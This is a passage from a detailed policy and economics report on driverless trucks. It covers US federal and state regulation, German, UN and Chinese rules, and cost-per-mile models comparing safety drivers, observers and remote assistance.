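The regulator, FMCSA, explained its position in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), a request for public comment. At Levels 0 to 3, a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel at all times, either driving or ready to take over. This rules out a Level 3 truck with an empty cab and a remote person receiving its takeover requests, an arrangement that SAE International's scale allows.

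A licensed driver in the seat is assumed to be able to take over in time, but a commercial license shows only that someone can drive a truck, not that they can act within seconds after hours of automation. In the truck experiments, average response times ranged from about a second for rehearsed drivers to more than 5 seconds for drivers resting with their eyes closed. Federal trucking rules set no minimum time for a takeover, so a Level 3 system could comply with them and still give its driver too little time.

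At Level 4, federal rules fall into three groups. Rules on maintenance, equipment and inspection bind the company that operates the truck, whether or not anyone is aboard. Rules on licenses, health and working hours have no one to apply to when the cab is empty. The third group, which causes the most difficulty, requires the driver to do something physical, such as setting out warning triangles. In a presentation, FMCSA (2023) acknowledged that no federal "guardrails" provided adequate oversight of companies using automated trucks.

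FMCSA holds that a remote driver who can take control on a public road should meet the same requirements as a driver in the cab, including the limits on hours and the rules on drugs and distraction. This makes sense as a minimum, since remote driving also requires alertness and quick reactions. But a commercial driving test does not cover steering by delayed video, and the delay impaired driving in several experiments Goodall reviewed.

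FMCSA has so far only asked questions about regulating remote assistants. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety* lists several, including whether assistants need experience as commercial drivers and whether the agency should limit their hours or the number of vehicles each one covers. According to Safety+Health, a workplace-safety magazine, FMCSA also asked how far its drug-testing and physical standards should apply to remote assistants.

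There is little evidence to guide the answers. No published experiment appears to compare truck drivers with other people as remote assistants. A single limit on vehicles per assistant would also be hard to justify, because the number an assistant can handle depends on how often the trucks need help.

### The delayed rule and the national strategy

FMCSA sent a draft rule for automated trucks to the White House for review in December 2023 but had not published a proposal by late October 2026. The Transportation Department's regulatory agenda, which the law firm Sidley (2026) dates to July 7, 2026, listed August as the target. Trucksafe, a trucking-compliance firm, notes that FMCSA classifies the rule as major.

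Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that the rule could change the requirements for commercial licenses, driver qualifications, drug and alcohol testing, vehicle operation, equipment and maintenance. FMCSA says the changes will "recognize the difference between human operators and ADS" (automated driving systems), according to Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* (2026).

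In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal with its August target date. An FMCSA official had just told a freight conference that several rules would come soon. The agency must publish the proposal, take comments and write a final version before the rule binds anyone.

The U.S. Department of Transportation published *America Leads* (2026), its strategy for 2026 to 2030, on September 3. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is non-binding guidance. The department promises to work on minimum performance standards for automated driving, voluntary guidance on remote operations, and procedures for emergency crews dealing with automated trucks. States keep control of licensing and traffic law, so a truck travelling from Texas to California may need a safety driver for part of the trip.

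The strategy also continues work on standards written for vehicles with a human driver. Overdrive reports that NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, moved in June 2026 to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to have a human driver. A truck without pedals or a steering wheel could not carry a safety driver. Police officers and technicians also could not get in and drive it off the road, so they would need another way to move it.

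### Warning triangles and beacons

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver must place warning devices, such as triangles, around it within ten minutes. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called this rule a "de facto ban" on driverless trucks, because a truck needed someone aboard to put out the devices.

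Roadside staff could hardly place the warning triangles instead, even if FMCSA allowed someone other than the driver to do it. A technician driving at 65 miles per hour covers about 11 miles in ten minutes. Even if technicians set off immediately, a company would need a team about every 22 miles, or 28 teams for the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso.

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused in December 2024. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency found that the request lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after FMCSA gave it a temporary waiver.

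The first waiver, in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025), ran from October 10, 2025, to January 9, 2026. The last, listed in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), was due to expire on October 9, 2026, but the five-year exemption for Level 4 trucks replaced it on October 7.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarizes Aurora's evidence from the first waiver. The company used the beacons on 34 trucks that traveled more than 500,000 miles, and reported no faults and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on. At least half of those miles must have had a safety driver, since Aurora had logged only 250,000 driverless miles by January.

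The beacons were in use for nearly 10 hours, and that time matters more here than the mileage. By the rule of three, no collisions in 10 hours is compatible with a rate of up to 3 / 10 = 0.3 per hour, or one collision for every 3.3 hours of stopped time. The real rate is almost certainly much lower, but 10 hours is too short to show whether beacons are as safe as triangles.

Aurora also submitted its own study and a Waymo-sponsored study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, both from 2022, before FMCSA's refusal. By the time the agency granted the exemption, it also had the record from the waivers, which required companies to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been.

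The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, asked what would happen if a truck tipped over or its lights failed. FMCSA replied that triangles can also fall over, and that an injured driver may never place them. It said it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often in such cases.

That reply shows a weakness in the old rule, which depends on the driver being uninjured and placing the devices correctly within ten minutes. But FMCSA had to decide whether the exemption would likely be at least as safe as the rule, and that remains unclear without data on how often either device fails.

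Land Line reports that the agency received more than 400 comments, with support from the American Trucking Associations and opposition from OOIDA, safety groups and individual truckers. In Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026), OOIDA says there is no substitute for a well-trained driver. That argument is more persuasive for work after a stop, when a person can see that a beacon has failed or walk back beyond a bend, than for watching an automated system for long hours, which people do poorly.

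A court case over the earlier waivers was still open in October. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by cargo van, petitioned a federal appeals court on September 8, saying that trucks with beacons instead of triangles put him at risk in Texas and Oklahoma. FMCSA called the danger speculative and questioned his right to sue. On October 5, the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case.

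Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal the material. Because his petition concerns the waivers, a ruling in his favor might not affect the exemption that replaced them.

### What the AMERICA DRIVES bill would change

The bill would settle much of this by statute. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would let Level 4 and 5 trucks operate between states with neither a driver on board nor a remote driver. One of its stated purposes is to override state laws that require a person in the truck. It would also permit cab-mounted beacons as warning devices.

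The bill defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who "is able to operate the vehicle". It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person sends when something happens on the road, to help the truck continue its trip. Because the first definition depends on what a person is able to do, an employee who can steer a truck at 10 mph as a last resort, as Tesla's staff can with its cars, would probably count as a remote driver even on a shift spent only giving advice. Waymo's tool for making a stopped car creep forward at a fixed steering angle would be harder to classify.

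The bill would give the Transportation Secretary until September 30, 2027, to update the trucking rules. Rules on hours, licenses, drug tests and physical fitness would not apply to a truck driving itself with no driver aboard. The bill sets no qualifications for remote assistants. It also forbids rules that "unduly" burden companies using automated trucks, which might give those companies grounds to challenge strict limits on how assistants work.

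The House referred the bill to committee when it was introduced. The bill had evidently not become law by October 2026, because if it had, Aurora would not have needed an exemption for its beacons.

The bill treats Level 4 as needing no human intervention, so safety depends on whether the truck can reliably stop by itself. But manufacturers assign the level themselves, and the bill as introduced does not require independent proof that a truck meets it.

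### Texas and California

Since 2017, Texas has allowed vehicles to drive with nobody aboard. Since May 2026, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, has required companies to get state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the automated system fails. The state can suspend or restrict an authorization if a vehicle endangers the public.

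The law does not require a human supervisor, either in the truck or working remotely. It relies on the company's assurance that the truck can operate safely without one, and outsiders cannot check that assurance while the evidence in safety cases remains private. Manufacturers don't have to accept operation without an observer just because the state permits it, and PACCAR still wants one in its trucks.

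California barred automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads until April 28, 2026. In August, it issued its first permits for automated trucks to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or below, except on a direct route between destinations.

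These permits cover the first of three stages in a plan that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed in 2025. *U.S., California Look to Accelerate Self-Driving Truck Deployment* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that a company starts by testing with a safety driver. After completing and reporting the required test miles, it can apply for a permit to test without a driver, and later for one to deploy its trucks. The company may charge for carrying freight during testing, but not for household moves, oversized loads, hazardous materials or bulk liquids that require a special license.

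The first stage depends on safety drivers catching the system's mistakes. Waymo's drivers did so in Phoenix, but the crashes in Tempe and on Interstate 10 show that safety drivers do not always prevent accidents.

California's proposal went further than federal rules on remote staff. It would have required test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants to meet state and federal requirements for commercial drivers, including licensing and hours of service. Companies must follow the wording of the adopted rules, which took effect in April 2026, rather than that of the proposal.

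The proposed duties could have affected the length of shifts for Aurora's remote assistants. The assistants work no more than 48 hours in any 7 days or 60 in any 8, with 12 hours off between shifts, all within the federal limits. But a 12-hour shift would break the 11-hour driving limit if a regulator counted all of an assistant's time at the desk as driving. It would be legal if that time counted as other work.

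A license requirement would also make it hard for a truck company to use assistants in the Philippines, as Waymo does for its cars. Truck-driving experience may help an assistant judge a blocked lane or a tight turn, and limits on hours may reduce mistakes late in a shift. Both are reasonable precautions, but there is no direct evidence that either makes remote assistance safer.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed a 2023 California bill to require a human driver in heavy automated trucks, but the governor vetoed it. On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California asked a state court in Alameda County to repeal the new regulations. Popa reports that the union accuses the DMV of avoiding its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks, and of failing to properly weigh the risk to other road users.

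When it proposed the rules, the DMV defended them as the most comprehensive in the country and said the stages would hold manufacturers to strict safety requirements. The lawsuit concerns how the department made its decision. A win for the union could temporarily halt truck testing in California, but it would not show that a truck is safer with a driver aboard.

### Germany, the United Nations and China

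Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can work remotely, does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and can approve a maneuver it proposes or switch off its automated system. Aurora's assistants do similar work. The vehicle must reach a safe stop by itself, so the law does not rely on a quick human response.

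A 2022 German ordinance required technical supervisors to have a driving license and an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification. Germany treated the job as mainly technical, while California's proposal treated it as mainly a driver's job. An engineer might understand a sensor fault more quickly than a truck driver, but a police officer's signal more slowly. Little evidence supports either requirement without a comparison of the two groups at work.

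Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, which also limits it to approved areas. The remote driver needs a license for that class of vehicle, and the approval covers both the vehicle and the data link. The evidence supports this combination better than a license requirement alone, because even a skilled driver cannot make up for a lost signal.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane. The United States has not adopted it. After requesting a takeover, the system must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts to stop the vehicle. Amendments extended the regulation to heavy vehicles, but the later increase in the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h applied only to cars and light vans.

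The average takeover time and buffer in researchers' recommended time budgets add up to 8.65 seconds, slightly less than 10 seconds. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's non-urgent trials took longer than 10 seconds, so the automatic stop is essential.

The system must also check that the driver is available, based on signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. These signs can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver knows what the traffic is doing. Ford's camera system had a similar limitation in the San Antonio crash.

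UN members have also been negotiating a broader regulation on automated driving. A US notice in the Federal Register describes a draft that covers how users and the system interact and requires a safety case and monitoring after vehicles enter service. The last two requirements, unlike the trucking rules, which mostly test the person in the driver's seat, would test the vehicle and its maker.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 under which automated freight trucks should "in principle" carry a safety officer. Fully automated taxis may instead use remote safety officers with local approval, at no more than three vehicles per officer.

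At that ratio, a fleet of 200 would need 67 people on duty, compared with 5 at Waymo's ratio. But Waymo's assistants only answer requests, while a safety officer may have to monitor the vehicles. Watching three vehicles would divide the officer's attention. The limit may therefore be too loose if the officer has to prevent crashes, and stricter than necessary if the officer only gives advice.

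## Cost models: what each form of supervision costs per mile

The average truck in the United States cost $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026), the trucking industry's research body. The driver is the largest item at $1.028 a mile, of which $0.818 is wages and $0.210 is benefits (Wolfe, 2026, *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*).

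The equipment, repair, tire and insurance costs below come from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), and the toll cost comes from Truck News' *Cost to operate a truck hit record $2.34 per mile in* (2026). The fuel cost is ATRI's total with fuel minus its total without fuel, and the permit cost is the remainder.

| Item | Cost per mile | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages and benefits | $1.028 | 44% |
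| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | 5% |
| Tires | $0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls | $0.043 | 2% |
| Permits and licenses | $0.008 | Under 1% |

The industry average covers several kinds of trucking. Truckload carriers, which fill a trailer with one customer's goods, are the closest match for a hub-to-hub service, and they spent only $2.21 a mile. FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* reports that among fleets of 101 to 250 trucks, driver wages were 72.5 cents a mile at truckload carriers and 95.3 cents at specialized carriers. A driverless truck therefore looks somewhat better against the industry average than against its most likely competitors.

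### The cost of a person's time

The cost of supervision depends on what the person earns, how many trucks they cover and how fast those trucks travel:

supervision cost per mile = hourly cost of the person / (trucks per person × average speed)

If a person costs $40 an hour, including benefits, and trucks average 55 mph, one person per truck costs $40 / 55 = $0.73 a mile.

| Trucks per person | Cost per mile | Saving compared with the row above |
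|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.727 | |
| 2 | $0.364 | $0.364 |
| 3 | $0.242 | $0.121 |
| 10 | $0.073 | $0.170 |
| 20 | $0.036 | $0.036 |
| 40 | $0.018 | $0.018 |

Replacing a person in each cab with remote staff who each cover 10 trucks saves 65 cents a mile. Raising the ratio from 10 trucks per person to 40 saves only 5 cents more, and eliminating the need for help entirely would save less than 2 cents beyond that. For a truck that drives 160,000 miles a year, the first change saves about $105,000 a year and the second about $8,700.

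ATRI's driver cost of $1.028 a mile is higher than 73 cents because the average truck is slower and its driver costs more per hour. ATRI's average costs of $2.336 a mile and $106.69 an hour imply a speed of about 46 mph, at which the driver costs about $47 an hour.

The formula counts only trucks on the road and people on duty, not the whole fleet and the whole remote staff.

Xue, Bert and colleagues (2025) use lower ratios than the 20 or more trucks per assistant that some of the staffing examples above allow. Their white paper for the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, *Measuring What Matters*, names no sponsor. It puts staffing at about one remote operator for every two trucks in pilot operations and one for up to 10 trucks in very mature ones. It puts the cost of each operator at $69,480 a year, which is $33.40 an hour over 2,080 paid hours. At 55 mph, remote staff would therefore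 cost 30 cents a mile in a pilot and 6 cents in a mature fleet with 10 trucks per operator.

The ratios are low because the operators Xue and colleagues describe monitor trucks in real time and disengage the automation in difficult situations. One source that Xue and colleagues cite for the ratios is a simulation of remote driving. Aurora's assistants only respond to requests from trucks, so each should be able to cover many more.

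### Equipment, technicians and other added costs

Xue and colleagues put a driverless truck's sensors, computers and backup systems at $100,000 to $250,000, plus $10,000 to install them. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) gives a range of $125,000 to $150,000 and forecasts a fall to $35,000 to $40,000 by 2035. For comparison, Axios puts the price of an ordinary tractor at about $200,000.

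The equipment's cost per mile depends on how far the truck travels before the equipment wears out. Equipment that costs $160,000 installed adds 20 cents a mile if the truck drives 800,000 miles in five years, the lifetime that Xue and colleagues assume. If the truck drives 85,991 miles a year, the average ATRI reports, it adds 37 cents a mile over the same five years.

Keeping the equipment working may cost more than remote assistance. Xue and colleagues allow 1.8 hours a day per truck for inspection, maintenance and repair, and $75,189 a year plus 24 percent in benefits for a technician. At 2,080 hours a year, the technician costs about $45 an hour. Technicians add about 18 cents a mile for a truck that averages 438 miles a day, or 160,000 a year, which is more than twice the cost of an assistant shared among 10 trucks. This excludes parts such as lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.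 A single lidar can cost over $20,000, so replacing one during the truck's life would add another 2.5 cents a mile.

Data is a smaller expense but can match the assistant's pay. At Xue and colleagues' prices, streaming from a truck costs $0.81 an hour and storing its records costs $1.60 an hour, a total of 4.4 cents a mile at 55 mph. An assistant shared among 20 trucks costs 3.6 cents a mile for each truck.

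They assume that each rescue of a stranded truck costs a flat $1,500 for safety and security staff at the scene. They estimate that one rescue in 10 also needs a $1,200 tow because the truck is blocking traffic. The average rescue therefore costs $1,620, excluding the rescue driver's pay and any penalties for late delivery. One rescue every 10,000 miles would add 16 cents a mile, and one every 100,000 miles would add less than 2 cents. A company that moved from 10 to 40 trucks per assistant would lose the entire saving if each truck then needed five or six more rescues a year.

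Automation could raise or lower insurance costs. Xue and colleagues assume, based on interviews with insurers, that a claim involving an automated truck costs 1.3 times as much as a conventional one. The total cost of claims would then fall by 35 percent if automated trucks crashed half as often as conventional trucks, but rise by 30 percent if they crashed just as often. The framework converts both changes into smaller changes in premiums.

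Insurance premiums are only part of what a crash can cost a large company. ATRI finds that fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in premiums, 5.4 cents in deductibles or self-insurance and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. Xue and colleagues leave personal-injury claims out of their cost per mile and suggest recording them as one-time losses. That makes ordinary operations easier to compare, but the cost per mile then doesn't show how much a serious driverless crash would cost.

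### How much a truck saves by driving more miles

A driverless truck does not have to stop for a driver to rest, so its owner can spread fixed costs over more miles. The average truck in ATRI's data covers about 344 miles on each of 250 working days. A truck that ran for 20 hours a day at 55 mph would cover 1,100 miles.

Extra mileage saves less on the truck itself than this comparison suggests, because driving wears the truck out. A truck that covers twice as many miles a year may need replacing in half the time. At the $187,999 purchase price and 800,000-mile life in Xue and colleagues' model, the truck costs 23.5 cents a mile, compared with 28.3 cents in ATRI's survey. Part of that roughly 5-cent difference may come from interest, which the model excludes, rather than from mileage.

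The gain is larger for costs that depend on time, such as parking, annual software licenses, and sensors that become obsolete before they wear out. It also depends on having freight to carry at night and in both directions. If a truck drives an extra 50,000 miles with an empty trailer, its cost per mile falls but its owner loses money.

Recruitment savings are easier to overlook. Xue and colleagues estimate that a large carrier spends $7,700 to hire each driver and replaces 72 percent of its drivers in a year. For a truck that covers 85,991 miles a year, recruitment adds about 6 cents a mile to the cost of pay and benefits.

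### Five ways to supervise the same truck

The next table combines these costs for a 600-mile highway trip. An ordinary truck, a Level 2 truck and a truck with an observer each drive 86,000 miles a year, and the other two each drive 160,000. Automation equipment costs $160,000 installed and lasts five years, except at Level 2, where the example assumes $10,000 spread over 500,000 miles.

Support in the driverless cases costs 47 cents a mile. This covers technicians, data, one assistant per 10 trucks, a rescue every 50,000 miles, terminal rent and local driving at each end. The remaining costs come from ATRI, with cheaper trucks in the two high-mileage cases. Fuel and insurance costs are the same in every case, so the differences come from supervision and the equipment it requires.

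| Case | Person in the cab | Automation equipment | Support | Other costs | Total per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | $1.03 | None | None | $1.31 | $2.34 |
| Level 2 driver | $1.03 | $0.02 | None | $1.31 | $2.36 |
| Level 4, driver may rest on board | $0.55 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $1.26 | $2.31 |
| Driverless, with observer | $1.03 | $0.37 | $0.47 | $1.31 | $3.18 |
| Driverless, with remote assistance | None | $0.20 | $0.47 | $1.26 | $1.93 |

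These totals are illustrations, not estimates of any company's costs. The last case costs 41 cents a mile, or 17 percent, less than the ordinary truck. Emptying the cab saves $1.03 a mile, but most of that is spent on equipment and on people elsewhere. Halving technicians' time would save 9 cents a mile, more than eliminating remote assistance would.

A Level 2 driver still costs a full wage and uses up permitted driving hours, as would a Level 3 driver in the United States, so the system has to pay for itself through less fuel, fewer crashes or easier recruitment. Current US rules do not allow the larger gain that McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* projects for places, China in particular, where regulators accept longer shifts or a truck no longer needs a second driver.

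The cost per mile of a driver who may rest on board depends heavily on pay. Driver costs for ATRI's average truck are about $88,400 a year. If the driver accepts the same amount for 160,000 miles, the driver cost falls to 55 cents a mile. If the driver is still paid by the mile at today's rate, the driver cost stays at $1.03 and the total rises to $2.79. This arrangement avoids the expense of local drivers and terminals, because the person aboard drives the streets at both ends.

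A driverless truck with an observer is the most expensive of the five, because the company pays for the automation and also pays someone for every hour the truck moves, just as it would pay a driver. Even if the observer earned $25 an hour, the total would be about $2.70 per mile.

A truck with only one observer also has to stop while that person sleeps. A company could keep the truck moving by changing observers at terminals, which would spread the equipment cost over 160,000 miles and lower the total to $2.96 per mile, but it would still pay one observer per truck at all times. A technician who rides in the rear seat on every trip costs about as much, but may save a separate callout when the truck breaks down.

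### Why short routes save less

Some hub-to-hub costs don't depend on the length of the trip. Xue and colleagues assume a local drive of 17.7 miles at each end, at $4 a mile, or $141.60 per trip. An ordinary truck would cover the same 35.4 miles for about $83 at ATRI's average cost per mile, so the local drives add about $59 to the cost of a hub-to-hub trip.

Terminals add other costs, such as trailer swaps, inspections and the detour. The right-hand column below includes $100 per trip for these costs. Both columns take their other figures from the driverless case with remote assistance.

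| Highway distance | Saving per highway mile, local driving only | Saving with another $100 per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | −$0.08 | −$1.08 |
| 230 miles | $0.25 | −$0.19 |
| 600 miles | $0.41 | $0.24 |
| 1,500 miles | $0.47 | $0.40 |

The driverless truck breaks even at about 117 miles in the first column and 314 in the second. McKinsey similarly considers routes under 100 miles unlikely to be profitable, and expects routes of 200 to 400 miles to become profitable only as hardware gets cheaper and the software needs less remote assistance.

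Automation also saves less time on short routes. One person can drive a 230-mile route both ways in under nine hours, within the legal limit, and a second driver can then take over. The truck can therefore run day and night without automation, though the owner still pays both drivers. On a 1,500-mile route, a lone driver has to stop for at least two long rests.

McKinsey calculates that automation would lower the total cost of ownership per mile by 42 percent on routes over 1,500 miles. An exhibit in the article shows longer routes shifting in favor of automated trucks after 2035. McKinsey, also a consulting firm, presents this as its own analysis and names no sponsor.

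The 42 percent cut is optimistic. On ATRI's average cost per mile, it would save 98 cents, almost as much as the entire cost of the driver, so other savings would have to cover almost all the cost of the equipment, control center, terminals and local drivers. In the example above, the saving on a 1,500-mile route is 20 percent. It would rise to 31 percent with cheaper equipment at $37,500, a 15 percent fuel saving and a 40 percent cut in insurance premiums.

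Part of the remaining gap may come from pay for nights away from home. McKinsey includes this pay, while an industry average understates it for the longest routes. McKinsey also expects remote operations to cost less over time, but that can explain only a few cents of the gap once an assistant covers 10 trucks.

### Goldman Sachs' forecast

Goldman Sachs estimates that a driverless truck in the United States cost about $8.56 a mile in 2025 and expects this to fall to $2.03 by 2035. Over the same period, it expects the cost of a human-driven truck to rise from $2.55 to $2.84, partly because of wages. On these estimates, driverless trucks become cheaper per mile in 2028. The estimates exclude corporate operating expenses, so a company could reach $2.03 a mile and still lose money after paying for its offices and research.

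Supervision accounts for little of that forecast fall of $6.53. Goldman Sachs expects the number of robotaxis per remote operator to rise from 6 in 2025 to 26 in 2035. If trucks followed the same path, supervision would fall from 12 cents a mile to 3 under the formula above, a saving of about 9 cents. Even replacing a full-time safety driver would account for only about a dollar of the fall.

In the underlying research note, *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools*, Chang, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) assume that the US fleet of automated trucks grows from very few to about 24,000 in 2030 and 161,000 in 2035. They name an increase in miles per truck as a key reason for the improvement, so the result depends on empty cabs chiefly because they let trucks run longer. If manufacturers or regulators kept observers aboard, the saving on drivers would disappear and much of the extra mileage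 would be harder to achieve.

Chang and colleagues expect the automated driver alone, including its hardware and remote operation, to cost more than $1 a mile in 2027 when a developer supplies it to truck owners. That is about what ATRI's average carrier pays a human driver. For the automated truck to be cheaper by 2028, the automated driver's cost would have to fall quickly, or there would have to be large savings elsewhere.

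Goldman Sachs also uses a high baseline for the human-driven truck. Its 2025 figure of $2.55 per mile is 21 cents above ATRI's industry average and 34 cents above ATRI's truckload average. With a lower baseline, the driverless truck would take longer to break even.

Goldman Sachs had earlier forecast a cost of $6.15 per mile in 2025, falling to $1.89 by 2030. Its newer estimate starts 39 percent higher and is still above $2 five years later. Because the forecast changed so much in a short time, 2028 is probably better treated as a scenario than as a date to plan around. Goldman Sachs also discloses in the research note that it does or seeks business with companies it covers, which include Aurora.

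### Other estimates and who paid for them

A study that Aurora commissioned from the consultancy Steer Group forecasts larger operating savings than Xue and colleagues assume. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* reports a 32 percent saving on fuel, 40 percent lower insurance premiums and more than double the use of each truck. At ATRI's prices, the fuel saving is worth about 15 cents a mile and the insurance saving about 4 cents.

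Xue and colleagues estimate fuel savings of 10 to 15 percent, or 5 to 7 cents per mile, citing sources that include Aurora and TuSimple. Smoother driving can save fuel whether or not anyone is aboard. The estimate that each truck's use would double, however, assumes that nobody in the cab has to rest.

*Cost Analysis of Driverless Truck Operations*, a 2020 paper by Engholm, Pernestål and Kristoffersson, sets out its calculation openly, according to *What will it cost to own & operate driverless trucks*, an interview by ITRL, a research center at Sweden's KTH university. Readers can therefore replace the assumed labor cost with their own. The Swedish Transport Administration, a public agency, funded some of the academic work, according to a project report by Engholm, Pernestål and colleagues.

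*Impacts of large-scale driverless truck adoption on the freight transport system* (Engholm, Kristoffersson and Pernestal, 2021) uses Sweden's national freight model to study two kinds of driverless system. In one, driverless trucks can use the whole road network. This would avoid two of the main costs of a hub-to-hub service: local drivers and terminals for changing between manual and automated driving.

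Some cost models leave out supervision. One comparison in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) adds €40,000 to the price of a truck, removes a driver who costs €0.33 a kilometer, and changes nothing else. If the truck drives 114,000 kilometers a year for five years, the equipment costs €0.07 a kilometer, which leaves a saving of €0.26. At the study's wage of €20 an hour and speed of 60 km/h, one remote person for every 10 trucks would cost €0.03 per truck-kilometer and reduce the saving to €0.23. With a person in every cab, the automated truck would cost €0.07 a kilometer more than a conventional one.

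Remote driving saves less because each person can drive only one truck at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and Verduijn, 2023) simulated freight tours in the Netherlands. The tours never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per truck to avoid delays, which cuts this labor cost by at least 40 percent. Allowing small delays reduced the need to as little as 0.4. In the 73-cent example, the two ratios give 44 and 29 cents a mile. The saving comes from sharing drivers between trucks whose driving times differ, so it would shrink if every truck left at once.

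Driverless trucks can also save money by taking different trips. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) modeled a freight network with 6,842 loads over four weeks. Savings, including the first and last miles, ranged from 20 percent with 50 driverless trucks in the more expensive scenario to 37 percent with 250 trucks in the cheaper one. In one case with 100 trucks, kilometers driven fell 13.0 percent because the trucks could run at night and never had to take a driver home. Lower labor costs brought the total saving to 25.2 percent.

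About half of the benefit in that case therefore came from better routing. An observer who must return home would reduce that part of the saving too, even if unpaid.

### Convoys with one driver at the wheel

Locomation, an automated-truck developer, planned to halve the labor cost per mile before trucks could run without people. It planned to run trucks in pairs, with a driver in each. If the driver in the second truck could rest on the way and later take the lead, the pair could keep both trucks moving for far longer than two ordinary drivers could. In the formula, this is two trucks per working person, which saves 36 cents a mile at $40 an hour and 55 mph.

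The company estimated a smaller net saving after subtracting the cost of its own service. FreightWaves' *Locomation’s autonomous truck platform promises serious cost, emissions savings*, written by one of the outlet's content-marketing writers, gives a cost of $1.46 a mile, compared with an ATRI average of $1.71 at the time. That cost is based on trucks running 20 to 22 hours a day and covering 240,000 miles a year, nearly three times ATRI's latest average.

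These are Locomation's own projections, and its view of the market proved far too optimistic. It expected to reach a billion autonomous miles in 2026, before anyone else in the industry. By October 2026, Aurora had reported just over half a million driverless miles.

The saving depended on the second driver being off duty. If that driver had to watch the road or respond to takeover requests, the convoy would still need one working driver per truck and would save almost no labor. The following truck therefore had to be able to stop safely by itself.

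Convoys can also save fuel, but not enough to replace the labor saving. *Electric Truck Platooning with Charging Consideration and Leader Swapping* (2025) notes that researchers often assume an energy saving of 5 or 10 percent for the following trucks. At ATRI's fuel cost, a 10 percent saving is about 5 cents a mile for the second truck, or 2.4 cents averaged over both trucks.

Researchers still propose human-led convoys. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) suggests that drivers could move to local trips, remote fleet oversight or the supervision of several vehicles. At the rates above, a driver leading two unoccupied trucks would cost 24 cents a mile for each of the three trucks. A remote assistant covering 10 trucks would cost 7 cents a mile for each truck, but the convoy would have a driver on the scene if a truck broke down.

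## Prices, accounts and mileage reported by truck companies

Aurora has two kinds of contract, and their prices can be used to check the cost models. Under Transportation as a Service, Aurora hauls the freight itself, holds the operating authority and insures the trucks. Under Driver as a Service, which Aurora plans to start in 2027, a carrier buys trucks fitted with Aurora's system and pays a fee per mile for it to drive them, according to MarketBeat.

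On its July 2026 earnings call, Aurora (2026) confirmed targets of "$2 plus" a mile for the first contract and "$0.85 plus" for the second. *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference* reported an earlier range of 65 to 85 cents, so the second target starts at the top of that range. Aurora has not published what individual customers pay.

### Hauling freight for $2 a mile

At a price of exactly $2 a mile, a carrier with ATRI's average truckload cost of $2.21 would lose 21 cents a mile. The driverless truck with remote assistance in the cost example above would make 7 cents a mile before spending on offices or research. Aurora expects a lower margin from hauling freight than from selling the automated driver.

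Aurora also expects 200 trucks to bring in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 paid miles a year, more than twice ATRI's average of 85,991.

### How much an 85-cent driver saves a carrier

Drivers cost carriers an average of $1.028 a mile in wages and benefits, according to ATRI, so a carrier paying a fee of 85 cents would save about 18 cents a mile. The saving may be smaller for truckload carriers. Those with 101 to 250 trucks pay 72.5 cents a mile in wages, or 93.5 cents with the industry's average benefits of 21 cents, so they would save less than 9 cents.

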